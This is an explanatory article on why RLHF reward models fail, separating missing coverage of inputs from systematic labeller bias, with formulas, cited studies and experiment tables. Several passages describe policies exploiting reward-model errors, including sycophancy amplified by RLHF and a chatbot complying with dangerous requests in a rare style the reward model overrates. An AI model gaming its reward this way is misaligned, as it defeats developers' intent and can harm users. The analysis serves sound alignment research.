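# Missing coverage and systematic label error: two sources of reward model failure and their remedies

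## How a reward model is learned, and two ways it can be wrong

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an answer. AI developers train one on judgements, from people or other AI systems, about which answers are better, and then use it to score answers that nobody has judged. They need it because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as tact or an explanation pitched at the right level, can't be written as a formula, and because no company can pay people to read every answer a language model produces during training. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three linked processes: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising a language model, called the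 policy, to score well.

A reward model's scores can be wrong for two different reasons. The model may have to score a kind of answer that labellers never judged, so its score is an extrapolation. Or the labellers may have judged many answers but erred in a consistent direction, so the model accurately reproduces their mistake.

### From comparisons to a score

A labeller reads a prompt x, such as a question about a drug dose, and two responses, y and y'. The labeller picks the better response, which gives a preference pair with a winner and a loser. Developers mostly collect comparisons because people find comparing responses easier than scoring them, and different people tend to score on different scales.

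The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If r is the logarithm of the strength, the formula becomes

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If the gap between the two scores is 0, labellers split evenly. If it is 1, about 73% choose the higher-scoring response, and if it is 3, about 95% do. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from the share of labellers who prefer a response. If 73% prefer y, the gap is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

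The model's predicted choice between two responses to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any function of the prompt to the scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and labels that compare responses to the same prompt give no basis for comparing the score of a poem with the score of a tax answer.

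In practice the reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood: they look for the parameters under which the recorded choices are most probable. This amounts to minimising the average, over all preference pairs, of

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

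If the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, the loss for that pair is 0.13. If it scores the winner 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the score reflects whatever standard the annotators use, on the responses sampled for them. That standard may differ from what the developers want, and the sampled responses may differ from the ones the reward model later has to score.

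### Optimising against the score

Once the reward model exists, developers can use it to change the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without a restraint this often ends in nonsensical text, so developers subtract a cost for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty. The policy π then maximises

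average of r̂(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r̂ is the learned score, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the price of movement. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that the new policy writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours responses that the starting model would almost never have written. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty as of 2026.

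The best possible policy under this objective multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r̂/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 0.5, if one response scores 3 points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 400, so the policy can move a long way despite the penalty.

Best-of-n selection needs no further training. The starting model writes n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the resulting KL divergence is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. For n = 100 this bound is about 3.6, but the effect on individual responses is large. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that best-of-n exactly reweights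 the starting model's responses by their rank in score. By its formula, with n = 100 and no tied scores, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as likely as before, and one at the 90th percentile almost never appears.

Either method changes which inputs the reward model has to score. In the standard recipe, the labelled pairs come from the starting model. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe how the policy's responses resemble the labelled ones less and less as training proceeds. The reward model becomes inaccurate on these responses, and the score keeps rising while quality as judged by humans stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. Casper and colleagues had already noted that a reward model tends to be inaccurate away from its training data, which is "precisely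 where the policy will learn to go".

The drift is also selective. If two responses are equally good by the developers' standard but the reward model overrates one, optimisation will favour the overrated one. Errors that looked small on average over the labelled data can therefore be large on average over the responses that optimisation favours. This holds whether the reward model guessed badly on an unfamiliar response or copied a mistake from its labellers.

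### Two terms in the error

Separating those origins requires three quantities. The first is the learned score, r̂. The second is the target reward, r*, which is the score a response should get by the standard the developers intend. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) defines a similar quantity as the evaluation a labeller would give after taking in everything relevant under the intended criterion. The third is the label-implied reward, r_lab, which is the score that unlimited labels from the actual labellers, on every input, would imply. Nobody can observe r_lab in full, but theorists work with similar quantities. Shapira and colleagues, for example, analyse a "population optimal reward", which assumes that the labellers' choice probabilities are known exactly and that the score function can take any shape.

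The total error is then a sum:

r̂ − r* = (r̂ − r_lab) + (r_lab − r*).

The recovery error, r̂ − r_lab, is the gap between the reward model's scores and what the labellers would say. Systematic label error, r_lab − r*, is the gap between what the labellers would say and what the developers want. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so the equation applies to the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, with r* in the same units as r̂ and r_lab.

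In an invented example, a user asks about a drug dose. Response A is confident but wrong, response B is hedged but right, and by the developers' standard A should score 2 points below B. The labellers cannot check the pharmacology, and 62% would choose A, which corresponds to scoring it 0.5 points above B. The labelled data contained no pharmacology prompts, so the reward model extrapolates from other topics and scores A 1.5 points above B. The total error is 3.5 points, of which 1.0 is recovery error and 2.5 is systematic label error. If the developers bought thousands of pharmacology comparisons from the same labellers, the recovery error would shrink towards zero, but the reward model would still score the wrong answer higher.

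Missing coverage is one cause of recovery error, but not the only one. It occurs when the reward model must score kinds of input that are absent from the labelled data. Almost every response is a new string of words, so coverage depends on whether the features that determine a response's reward also occur in the labelled data, a condition known as latent overlap.

One source of error is sampling noise. If 60% of all labellers would prefer y to y', a sample of 20 will still show a majority for y' about one time in eight. More labels fix this, but how quickly depends on which responses they cover. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the excess loss of a reward model refitted with extra weight on labelled pairs that the current policy is likely to generate. The bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of labels, but it grows in proportion to the largest weight. So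 when the policy favours responses that were rare in the labelled data, even a large dataset can contain little usable information about them.

Another cause is underfitting, where the reward model fails to match the labels even on familiar inputs because it is too small or its training stopped too early. Lambert lists both causes among the possible sources of over-optimisation, calling them estimation error and approximation error, and adds optimisation error in training the policy. Optimisation error is outside the sum, which concerns only the score.

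Systematic label error also differs from random carelessness. Suppose labellers press the wrong button 10% of the time, at random. A true split of 73 to 27 becomes roughly 68 to 32, so the better response stays ahead, and with enough labels the reward model will learn to prefer it. A consistent bias, such as a preference for confident answers, moves the split in one direction and can put the worse response ahead. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which examines how labellers' working conditions shift their judgements, notes that neural networks often tolerate a good deal of random label corruption, whereas standard training does not remove directional error and a larger dataset does not reliably help. Its evidence comes from supervised learning in general, not from experiments on reward models. The conclusion hardly depends on that evidence, because more labels from the same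 people bring r̂ closer to r_lab without changing r_lab.

### Three meanings of "misspecification"

Researchers often call systematic label error "reward misspecification", which is confusing because they also use the term for at least two other faults.

Systematic label error means that the labels diverge from the target reward even on inputs that have plenty of labels. A reward model can fit such labels well and still be wrong. Xing gives the simplest case, in which each response has a target reward R and some surface appeal b, such as a familiar format, and labellers' log-odds of preferring one response to another depend on the differences in both. The score βR + b, where β measures how closely the labellers attend to real quality, then satisfies the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. A reward model that learns this score predicts the labellers' choices as well as possible, but it ranks two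 responses the wrong way round whenever the worse one's advantage in appeal is larger than β times the difference in R.

A second fault, which belongs to the recovery error, is that the family of reward models is too narrow to represent the labellers' judgements. Ackermann and colleagues analyse this case when they treat over-optimisation as a shift in inputs "under model misspecification". It resembles fitting a straight line to a curve, where the best line depends on where the data points are, and a line that fits well on the left may be far off on the right. Likewise, a reward model fitted to the starting model's responses is the best available approximation on those responses, but generally a worse one on the optimised policy's responses. Collecting more labels of the same kind, even unlimited correct ones, may not fix this.

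The remaining fault is in the preference formula, since labellers may not choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Xing constructs an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose target rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Some differences are easier to notice than others, so about 60% of labellers prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry fit still ranks B above A, because B's large win over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. No three scores can reproduce these percentages, so r_lab is no longer a single well-defined quantity, and the best-fitting scores depend on how often each pair is compared.

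Xing tested for this in real data, using 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two language models. The part of the voting pattern that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the total, against an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The formula is therefore wrong for these votes, but the best scores lose only about 0.003 bits of information per comparison, and part of that is noise. The test also pools votes over many prompts and voters, which can produce inconsistent patterns, and the result weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. This evidence doesn't show that the formula is harmless everywhere, but it suggests that the formula's misfit is a smaller worry than biased labels. Shapira and colleagues also give a theoretical reason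 to treat the two problems separately. They prove that a labeller bias towards agreeing with the user still tilts the fitted reward that way when the Bradley–Terry model fits poorly, provided the bias is large enough relative to the misfit.

Casper and colleagues include under "problem misspecification" the difficulty of expressing one person's values, or a whole society's, as a single reward function. This is closest to a fault in the preference formula. They separately discuss reward models that generalise badly from correctly labelled data, which is closer to recovery error, and the gap between what people approve of and what benefits them, which is closer to systematic label error.

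Telling the two failures apart matters in practice because their remedies differ in cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists fact-checking, expert labels and grounding in retrieved documents as remedies for a preference for fluent wrong answers, and repeated rounds of data collection and adversarial prompts as remedies for a shift in the policy's outputs. A developer facing missing coverage needs judgements on new kinds of response, and the usual labellers may be good enough to provide them. If those labellers are consistently wrong, the developer has to pay for better judgements of responses that already have plenty of labels, and each of these, from a pharmacist for instance, is likely to cost far more than an ordinary one.

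## Missing coverage: inputs that the labels do not reach

Missing coverage is an old problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, often from records rather than experiments. Suppose epidemiologists want to estimate a drug's average effect from hospital records. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, but the records show only one of them. The epidemiologists infer the other from similar patients, which works under three assumptions that Zivich, Cole and Westreich set out in *Positivity* (2022).

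Consistency means that the outcome on record for a treated patient is the outcome that patient has under treatment. Unconfoundedness means that, among patients with the same recorded traits, who got the drug is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Positivity, or overlap, means that patients of every kind had some chance of getting the drug and some chance of not getting it:

0 < P(drug | traits) < 1.

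Doctors do not knowingly give penicillin to patients who are allergic to it, so hospital records hold almost no outcomes for allergic patients on penicillin. If the chance that an allergic patient receives penicillin is exactly zero, the data do not define an average outcome for allergic patients on the drug.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply these assumptions to reward models. The treatment is the triple that a labeller sees, a prompt x with responses y and y', and the outcome is the labeller's choice. They write L(x; y, y') for the choice a labeller would make on a given triple. Consistency means that the recorded choice equals L(x; y, y') for the triple shown. Unconfoundedness means that which triples labellers see is unrelated to what they prefer. It fails if, for example, medical experts write most of the niche medical prompts and also like answers full of jargon. Positivity means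 that every triple has some chance of appearing in the data.

If all three assumptions hold, the average choice on any triple equals the average recorded label for that triple, and inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives the difference in the label-implied reward r_lab. The assumptions could all hold even if every labeller preferred wrong answers.

### Why literal overlap fails for text

A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every string a probability above zero, so its responses might technically pass the positivity test, but passing is of no practical use. Probabilities sum to one, so at most a million triples can each have a chance of one in a million or more of appearing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so any dataset misses almost all of them.

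Statisticians often need a stronger condition, strict overlap, which keeps every probability at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proved that strict overlap becomes more restrictive as the number of recorded traits grows. Strict overlap then requires the treated and untreated groups to have nearly the same average on almost all traits, unless the traits are strongly correlated. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, recording more traits usually makes unconfoundedness more believable but overlap less believable.

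Text is an extreme case. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study how an email's politeness affects the time it takes to get a reply. The email's topic also affects reply time. Adjusting for the whole text would account for topic, but the text also determines whether the email is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1 and overlap fails. They instead learn a short summary of the email that keeps what affects reply time and drops what only indicates tone. Polite and rude emails can then have the same summary, so overlap can hold for summaries.

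### Overlap in the features that matter

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take a similar approach, with two further assumptions. One, latent sufficiency, is that a limited set of features determines the reward, so two texts with the same features get the same reward, whatever their wording. Some features, z^X, come from the prompt alone, such as its topic or the type of task. Others, z^T, come from the response read together with the prompt, such as factual correctness, tone or length. The prompt features matter because they interact with the others. For example, the best length differs between a summary and a short story.

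Latent positivity, which is the latent overlap of the previous section, requires every combination of these features to have some chance of occurring in the labelled data:

0 < P(Z^X = z^X, Z^T = z^T, Z'^T = z'^T) < 1,

where the primed features belong to the other response. Their proposition states that latent sufficiency and latent positivity, together with consistency and unconfoundedness, make the average choice on an unseen triple predictable:

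average of L(x; y, y') = average label among triples with the same z^X, z^T and z'^T.

The proof starts from sufficiency, which means that a labeller's choice depends on the texts only through their features. The choice on the unseen triple is then the choice for its combination of features, so consistency and unconfoundedness carry over from texts to features. Latent positivity means that this combination occurs in the data, so we can find its average label there. A reward model can therefore score an answer about tax law that nobody has judged, if labellers have judged other tax answers of the same correctness, tone and length.

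Taken literally, this still requires a great many comparisons. With 10 yes-or-no features per response, there are 1,024 types of response and about a million pairs of types for each kind of prompt. With 20 features, there are about a trillion pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula reduces the number of comparisons needed because its score gaps add up. If 73% of labellers prefer type A to type B and 73% prefer B to C, the formula implies that 88% prefer A to C, so nobody needs to compare A with C directly. Each type then needs only a chain of comparisons linking it to the others, rather than a direct comparison with every one of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar accordingly describe their assumptions as sufficient for prediction, but not strictly necessary.

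A harder problem is that the developer has no list of the relevant features. The reward model has to learn them from the same data, and it may include a feature that only correlates with the relevant ones, or omit a relevant one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives conditions under which the relevant features can be recovered, up to a reversible recoding. The data must come from several environments that differ only in the irrelevant features, while the link from relevant features to reward stays the same. Developers who collect preferences from one chat product have no particular reason to think their data meet these conditions.

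### Strict violations and near-violations

Coverage can fail in two degrees. In a strict violation, a combination of features has no chance of appearing in the labelled data, so even infinite data from the same source would not determine its reward. In a near-violation, the combination appears, but rarely. If it appears once in 100,000 comparisons, a million labels will contain about ten examples, which are too few to estimate its reward well, although infinite data would determine it.

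Epidemiologists distinguish deterministic from stochastic violations of positivity. Zivich and colleagues describe the deterministic kind as a problem of identifiability and the stochastic kind as a problem of estimability. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) adds that a deterministic violation always comes with a stochastic one, since if a group cannot get a treatment, no sample will contain a treated member of that group.

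A gap in a dataset does not by itself establish a strict violation. Zivich and colleagues give an invented sample in which all 15 people with a certain pair of traits received the treatment. People with those traits may always receive it, or 1% of them may not and none of those happened to be sampled. If 1% go untreated, the chance of seeing no untreated person among 15 is 0.99^15, or 86%, so the sample does little to distinguish the two explanations. Choosing between them takes background knowledge about how the data arose. Similarly, if a reward model's training set has no examples of legal advice in Welsh, a developer can call this a strict violation only with such knowledge, for instance that the prompts came only from English-speaking users.

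### Two experiments on thin and missing coverage

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a near-violation with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which responses are scored from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They labeled each pair of responses by which had the higher reward, breaking ties at random. They then drew training sets of 15,000 pairs each, which differed in the correlation between the responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following. The reward models were trained on only the texts and labels, so they had to learn the two qualities without the scores.

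One test set had the same correlation as the training data. The other contained only conflicting pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

When one response is better on both qualities, any positive weighting of the two picks the right winner, so the pair gives the reward model no information about the weights. Only conflicting pairs, in which each response is better on one quality, provide that information. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of conflicting pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. That gives 50% at a correlation of 0, about 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback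 dataset is 0.63, so a developer who used the data unfiltered would be close to the third row of the table.

At a correlation of 0.9, the gap between the two columns is 9.8 points. Conflicting pairs are 4.8 points harder even without any correlation in training, presumably because the two responses tend to be closer in total reward, so thin coverage accounts for about half of the gap. Underfitting may also explain part of the drop from 64.5% to 57.8%, because an underfitted model's errors depend on the mix of training pairs. The labels contained almost no noise, yet accuracy on familiar pairs stayed below 70%, which suggests that the reward models, small networks on top of a frozen language model, could not estimate the two qualities well from the text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the drop to near-violation and expect infinite data to cure it, but they did not test this by varying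 the size of the training set.

Their other experiment includes the case where some combinations of prompt type and objective are missing entirely. It uses HH-RLHF, a dataset with two parts. In one, labellers chose the more helpful response, and in the other, the more harmless one. The prompts also differ, because people testing for harm write provocative prompts. Earlier researchers had added synthetic labels that judge each pair of responses by the other objective too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary the share of training examples in which the prompt type matched the labeller's objective, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. They used 30,000 examples in each training run and gave the models the objective but not the prompt type.

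The accuracies below are for three models on mismatched cases, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness. The base model takes the objective as one more input. The second model computes one set of features and has a separate output for each objective. A third version adds an adversarial penalty that discourages features from which the objective can be guessed.

| Matched share in training | Base | Separate outputs | Separate outputs with penalty |
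|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With no mismatched examples in training, all three models score just below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. On matched cases the same models score between 64% and 68%, so an ordinary test on held-out data would not have revealed the problem. The last two rows are the most instructive comparison. When 10% of the examples are mismatched, about 3,000 of them, the penalty gains three points over the base model. When there are none, it scores slightly below the base model. Better architecture can get more out of rare examples, but here it did not make up for their absence.

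Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say only that latent overlap is "likely violated" at 100%. They are right to be cautious, because some prompts in the helpful part may resemble those in the harmless part, which would leave a little overlap. The mismatched labels are also synthetic, so the accuracies measure agreement with another model's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Why a low test error does not guarantee a good policy

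In both experiments, accuracy on familiar inputs hid the problem. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) studies how general this is. In the paper's terms, an error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has low average error on the labelled distribution but the policy that maximises its score has high regret. Regret is the policy's shortfall in true reward, scaled from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution counts as safe, for a given error tolerance ε and regret limit L, if every reward model within the tolerance leads to a policy with regret below the limit.

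One of the authors, who published a summary as Lukas (2025), begins with a positive result. If every input has some chance of appearing in the data, then a small enough error does guarantee low regret. The trouble is how small. The guarantee holds if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · (probability of the rarest input) · L,

where R is the true reward, J is a policy's total reward and γ is the rate at which later rewards lose value. The error is a fraction of the range of R. The factors involving γ, J and R come to less than one, so if the rarest input has a probability of one in a billion and the regret limit is 0.1, the average error must be below one ten-billionth. The authors also show that no guarantee can do better than this by more than a factor of √2.

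For a fixed tolerance, the distribution is unsafe whenever some bad policy keeps to inputs that make up less than a share ε of the data. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. It could comply in many styles, some of which are bound to be rare in the labelled data, such as harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose this style makes up one in 10,000 labelled inputs, and the reward model overrates it by the full range of the reward. This raises the average error by only 0.0001. A developer who accepts an average error of 0.01 will accept this reward model, and a policy that maximises its score may answer dangerous requests in this style.

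Sometimes no way of distributing the labels across inputs is safe. If there are 100 harmful styles with no inputs in common, their shares of the data sum to at most 1, so at least one style has a share of 1% or less. A reward model can be wrong about every input in that style and still be within an error tolerance of 1%.

The KL penalty does not remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove that, in standard RLHF, a data distribution is still unsafe if every prompt has some bad response that is unlikely enough under the starting model. Under the formula for the best penalised policy with β = 0.5, a response that starts with a probability of one in a million becomes as likely as all the others combined if its score is about 7 points higher. Overestimating a bad response by that much adds little to the average error, because the response is so rare in the data.

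These results concern near-violations, since they allow every input a positive probability. They are also worst-case results, because a distribution counts as unsafe if a single harmful reward model fits within the tolerance, however unlikely training is to produce it. Lukas calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are too immature for high-stakes use, and leaves open how many real failures they explain. The theorems do show that a good average score on held-out labels is not sufficient assurance about a policy whose training will search for the reward model's errors.

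Some older evidence from toy problems suggests that real training can find such reward models. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) trained reward networks on comparisons that a program generated from the true reward. The labels had no systematic error, so this is an unusually clean case of missing coverage. In one environment, two rooms joined by a small doorway, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The policy that supplied the comparisons mostly stayed there, so the data barely covered the outer room, and the networks gave some places in it spuriously high scores. That policy still did well. But when the researchers froze the reward network and optimised new policies for it from scratch, many did much worse than the original, and some earned almost no true reward. Averaging the scores of five networks eliminated these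 failures.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the researchers gave the original policy between 1 million and 8 million training steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more steps, the original policy improved, but new policies trained from scratch on its reward model did worse. The researchers suspect that a skilled policy produces almost only good behaviour, so the comparisons cover little of the clumsy movement a new policy starts with. They didn't see this effect in their simpler environments, and they warn that their findings may not carry over to larger systems.

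### Do the labels fix the reward where there are none?

Researchers often summarize the argument about missing coverage by saying that labels do not determine the reward for inputs that the labelled data does not cover. The full argument has three premises.

- Labels give direct information only about kinds of input that occur in the labelled data.
- Reward functions can agree on all of those inputs and differ on others.
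- The reward model has to score some of the others.

If these hold, the scores on uncovered inputs depend on something besides the labels.

Labels give information only about the inputs they cover. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) makes the general point that the distribution of the data defines an average outcome only for inputs within its support, so any inference beyond it needs an additional assumption. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for agents that move through a sequence of states. Even unlimited comparisons, from labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, do not determine the reward on any step that cannot occur in the compared behaviour. Richer labels do not remove this limit by themselves. *Variance-aware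 Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds judgements of whether single responses clear fixed thresholds, which determine more about the reward than comparisons do, but its result also holds only "on the support of the prompt–response distribution".

Whether a reward model has to score uncovered inputs depends on what counts as uncovered. Under latent overlap, new wording alone does not make an input uncovered. Pfister and Bühlmann make the same point mathematically. If a function varies only with its first coordinate, an input can be far from all the data in the other coordinates without requiring extrapolation. Missing coverage may also be harmless. Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity about the reward doesn't matter if every candidate reward leads to the same policy. But they add that this is not guaranteed when a developer learns a reward in one environment and uses it in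 another with very different reachable states, and that the result will then mostly reflect the learning algorithm's tendencies. Optimisation makes harm more likely because it favours whatever the reward model overrates.

The premise that reward functions can agree on the covered inputs and differ elsewhere is the most open to attack, because it depends on which functions the developer considers. If every function is allowed, the premise is trivially true, since adding 10 points to every uncovered input turns any function that fits the labels into another that fits just as well. But if the reward is a straight line in some feature, two points determine it everywhere, and the altered function is not a straight line. With a correct family of functions, labels from one region therefore determine the reward in another. Pfister and Bühlmann list several kinds of assumption that make this possible,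 including a fixed formula, a general property such as smoothness or periodicity, and a known mechanism such as a law of physics. Latent sufficiency is an assumption of this sort. It lets labels on some texts determine the reward of others, and nobody could train a useful reward model without something like it.

The objection is sound, but predictions then depend on choosing the right family, and the labels cannot confirm that choice where there are no labels. Pfister and Bühlmann fitted straight lines to two simulated datasets, one from a linear process and one from a curved one. The typical errors were 0.31 and 0.30, so both fits looked equally good on the available data. Beyond that data, the line was right for the linear process and misleading for the curved one. Labels can rule out a family that fits them badly, but a good fit does not show whether the family holds further out. Zivich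 and colleagues similarly treat statistical models as outside information that helps under the further assumption that the model's form is right.

Neural networks also have unstated assumptions of this sort built in. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that simple networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and block negative ones, quickly become linear outside the range of their training data. Given sufficiently varied data, they can therefore match a target that is close to linear in that region, but they will miss most others. There is no evident reason why human approval should be linear in a language model's internal features. The theorem also doesn't automatically apply to other networks. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that GELU units, a smooth alternative that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used in their reward models, behave differently in a network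 from what a single unit would suggest.

Pfister and Bühlmann propose a weaker assumption, that the function changes no faster outside the data than inside it, which yields a range instead of a single value. Suppose that labellers have judged answers of 100 to 300 words, and that within this range each additional 100 words changes the reward by anything from −1 to +2 points. A 500-word answer that is alike in other respects then has a reward between 2 points below and 4 points above that of a 300-word answer. The width of this range measures how much uncertainty the labels leave about the reward. But if readers lose patience at 400 words, the reward will drop faster than it ever did in the data, and the range will be wrong.

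A developer can test extrapolation indirectly by withholding one kind of prompt, training on the rest and comparing the scores with the withheld labels. Success is evidence that the family works for that kind of prompt, and it makes success on similar kinds more plausible. A developer who relies on this result for a kind with no labels is assuming that the new kind resembles the withheld one in whatever made the test succeed. The HH-RLHF models could have passed such a test on many topics within the helpful prompts, and they would still have done little better than chance at scoring the helpfulness of replies to provocative prompts.

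## Systematic label error: labels that are wrong where data is dense

Systematic label error affects inputs with plenty of labels, where a reward model does not have to extrapolate. More labels from the same people won't fix it. The reason is clearest when we write their bias into the formula for how they choose.

### A bias term

As in Xing's example of surface appeal, suppose that labellers act on

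r_lab(x,y) = r*(x,y) + θ · δ(x,y).

Here δ marks a feature that should not affect the score, such as a confident tone, and θ is the weight that labellers give it. In the simplest case, δ is 1 for a confident response and 0 for a hedged one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a labeller prefers y to y' is then

σ( r*(x,y) − r*(x,y') + θ · [δ(x,y) − δ(x,y')] ).

The bias cancels out when both responses have the same tone, but if only one is confident, the gap moves by θ in its favour, which can put the worse response ahead.

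Maximum likelihood reproduces this bias faithfully. Let p be the share of all labellers who choose y, and q the share that the reward model predicts. The average loss on the pair is

−p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. With unlimited labels, a sufficiently flexible reward model therefore settles on a score gap of log(p/(1 − p)), and that equals the target gap plus the bias. The labels determine only the sum of the two.

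In an invented example, a confident response A is 0.5 points worse than a hedged response B, and θ is 1. Under the target reward, 38% of labellers should choose A, but 62% do. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for A's score minus B's, assuming that exactly 62% of the labels in each sample favour A.

| Number of comparisons | Interval for the score gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.8 to 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
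| 10,000 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

The interval from ten comparisons is wide enough to include the target gap of −0.5, but the interval from a hundred excludes it. Further labels narrow the interval around +0.5, so a developer who treats it as a measure of uncertainty about quality becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

Optimisation then enlarges the effect. In the best KL-penalised policy, the bias multiplies the odds of a confident response over a hedged one by e^(θ/β), which is about 7 when θ = 1 and β = 0.5.

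Real labellers will not share a single θ, and the same person may care more about tone on a medical question than on a recipe. The argument holds as long as these leanings do not cancel out.

### Noise, disagreement and the labeller's state

Random noise, such as labellers pressing the wrong button, cancels out. If it affects fewer than half of the labels, it should make a reward model less confident without changing which response scores higher.

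Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect of random label errors on HH-RLHF by swapping winner and loser in a random share of its 160,800 training pairs. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels. For a small reward model of 86 million parameters, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the training labels were wrong and by 4.5 points when 30% were. The average score gap between winner and loser shrank much faster, halving at about 16% wrong labels in this model and at about 33% in one with 2 billion parameters. When half the labels were swapped, so that they carried no information, the share of confident correct predictions dropped from 39% to almost zero, but confident wrong predictions did not increase. A consistent bias, by contrast, makes a reward model confidently wrong on the pairs it affects.

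The model trained on pure noise still tended to give longer responses higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.39), so a reward model can have a preference for length that did not come from the labellers. Wu also found that reversing the 30% of labels on pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Neither condition imitates a bias towards a feature such as tone, though, so the experiment does not measure how harmful such a bias would be.

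Wu tested for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. Fifty crowdworkers chose one response from each pair they saw, and on 200 occasions the next page presented the rejected response as their choice. They did not object in 91% of these cases, and many justified the switched choice. This suggests that many preferences between chatbot answers are weak, but it does not show that the original choices were wrong or biased in any particular direction.

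*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that when a response has both strengths and weaknesses, labellers judge it by whichever aspect is most salient, and that time pressure pushes them towards superficial features. Weak preferences therefore produce mostly noise if different labellers notice different aspects, but bias if nearly all of them notice tone before accuracy.

People may also disagree because they want different things. One reader likes short answers and another likes long ones, and neither is mistaken. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reviews research on such differences, including evidence that people's beliefs and identities affect which language they label as toxic. It also covers arguments for preserving minority judgements instead of merging them into a majority. If 60% of labellers like short answers, a single reward model will favour them. That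 is a systematic label error only if it conflicts with the developers' standard.

One rough test is whether labellers would change their choice after learning the relevant facts. A labeller who preferred an answer with the wrong drug dose would, but one who likes short answers would not. A preference for reassuring answers is harder to classify, because a labeller may know that an answer is false and prefer it anyway. The developers then have to decide whether their standard permits this.

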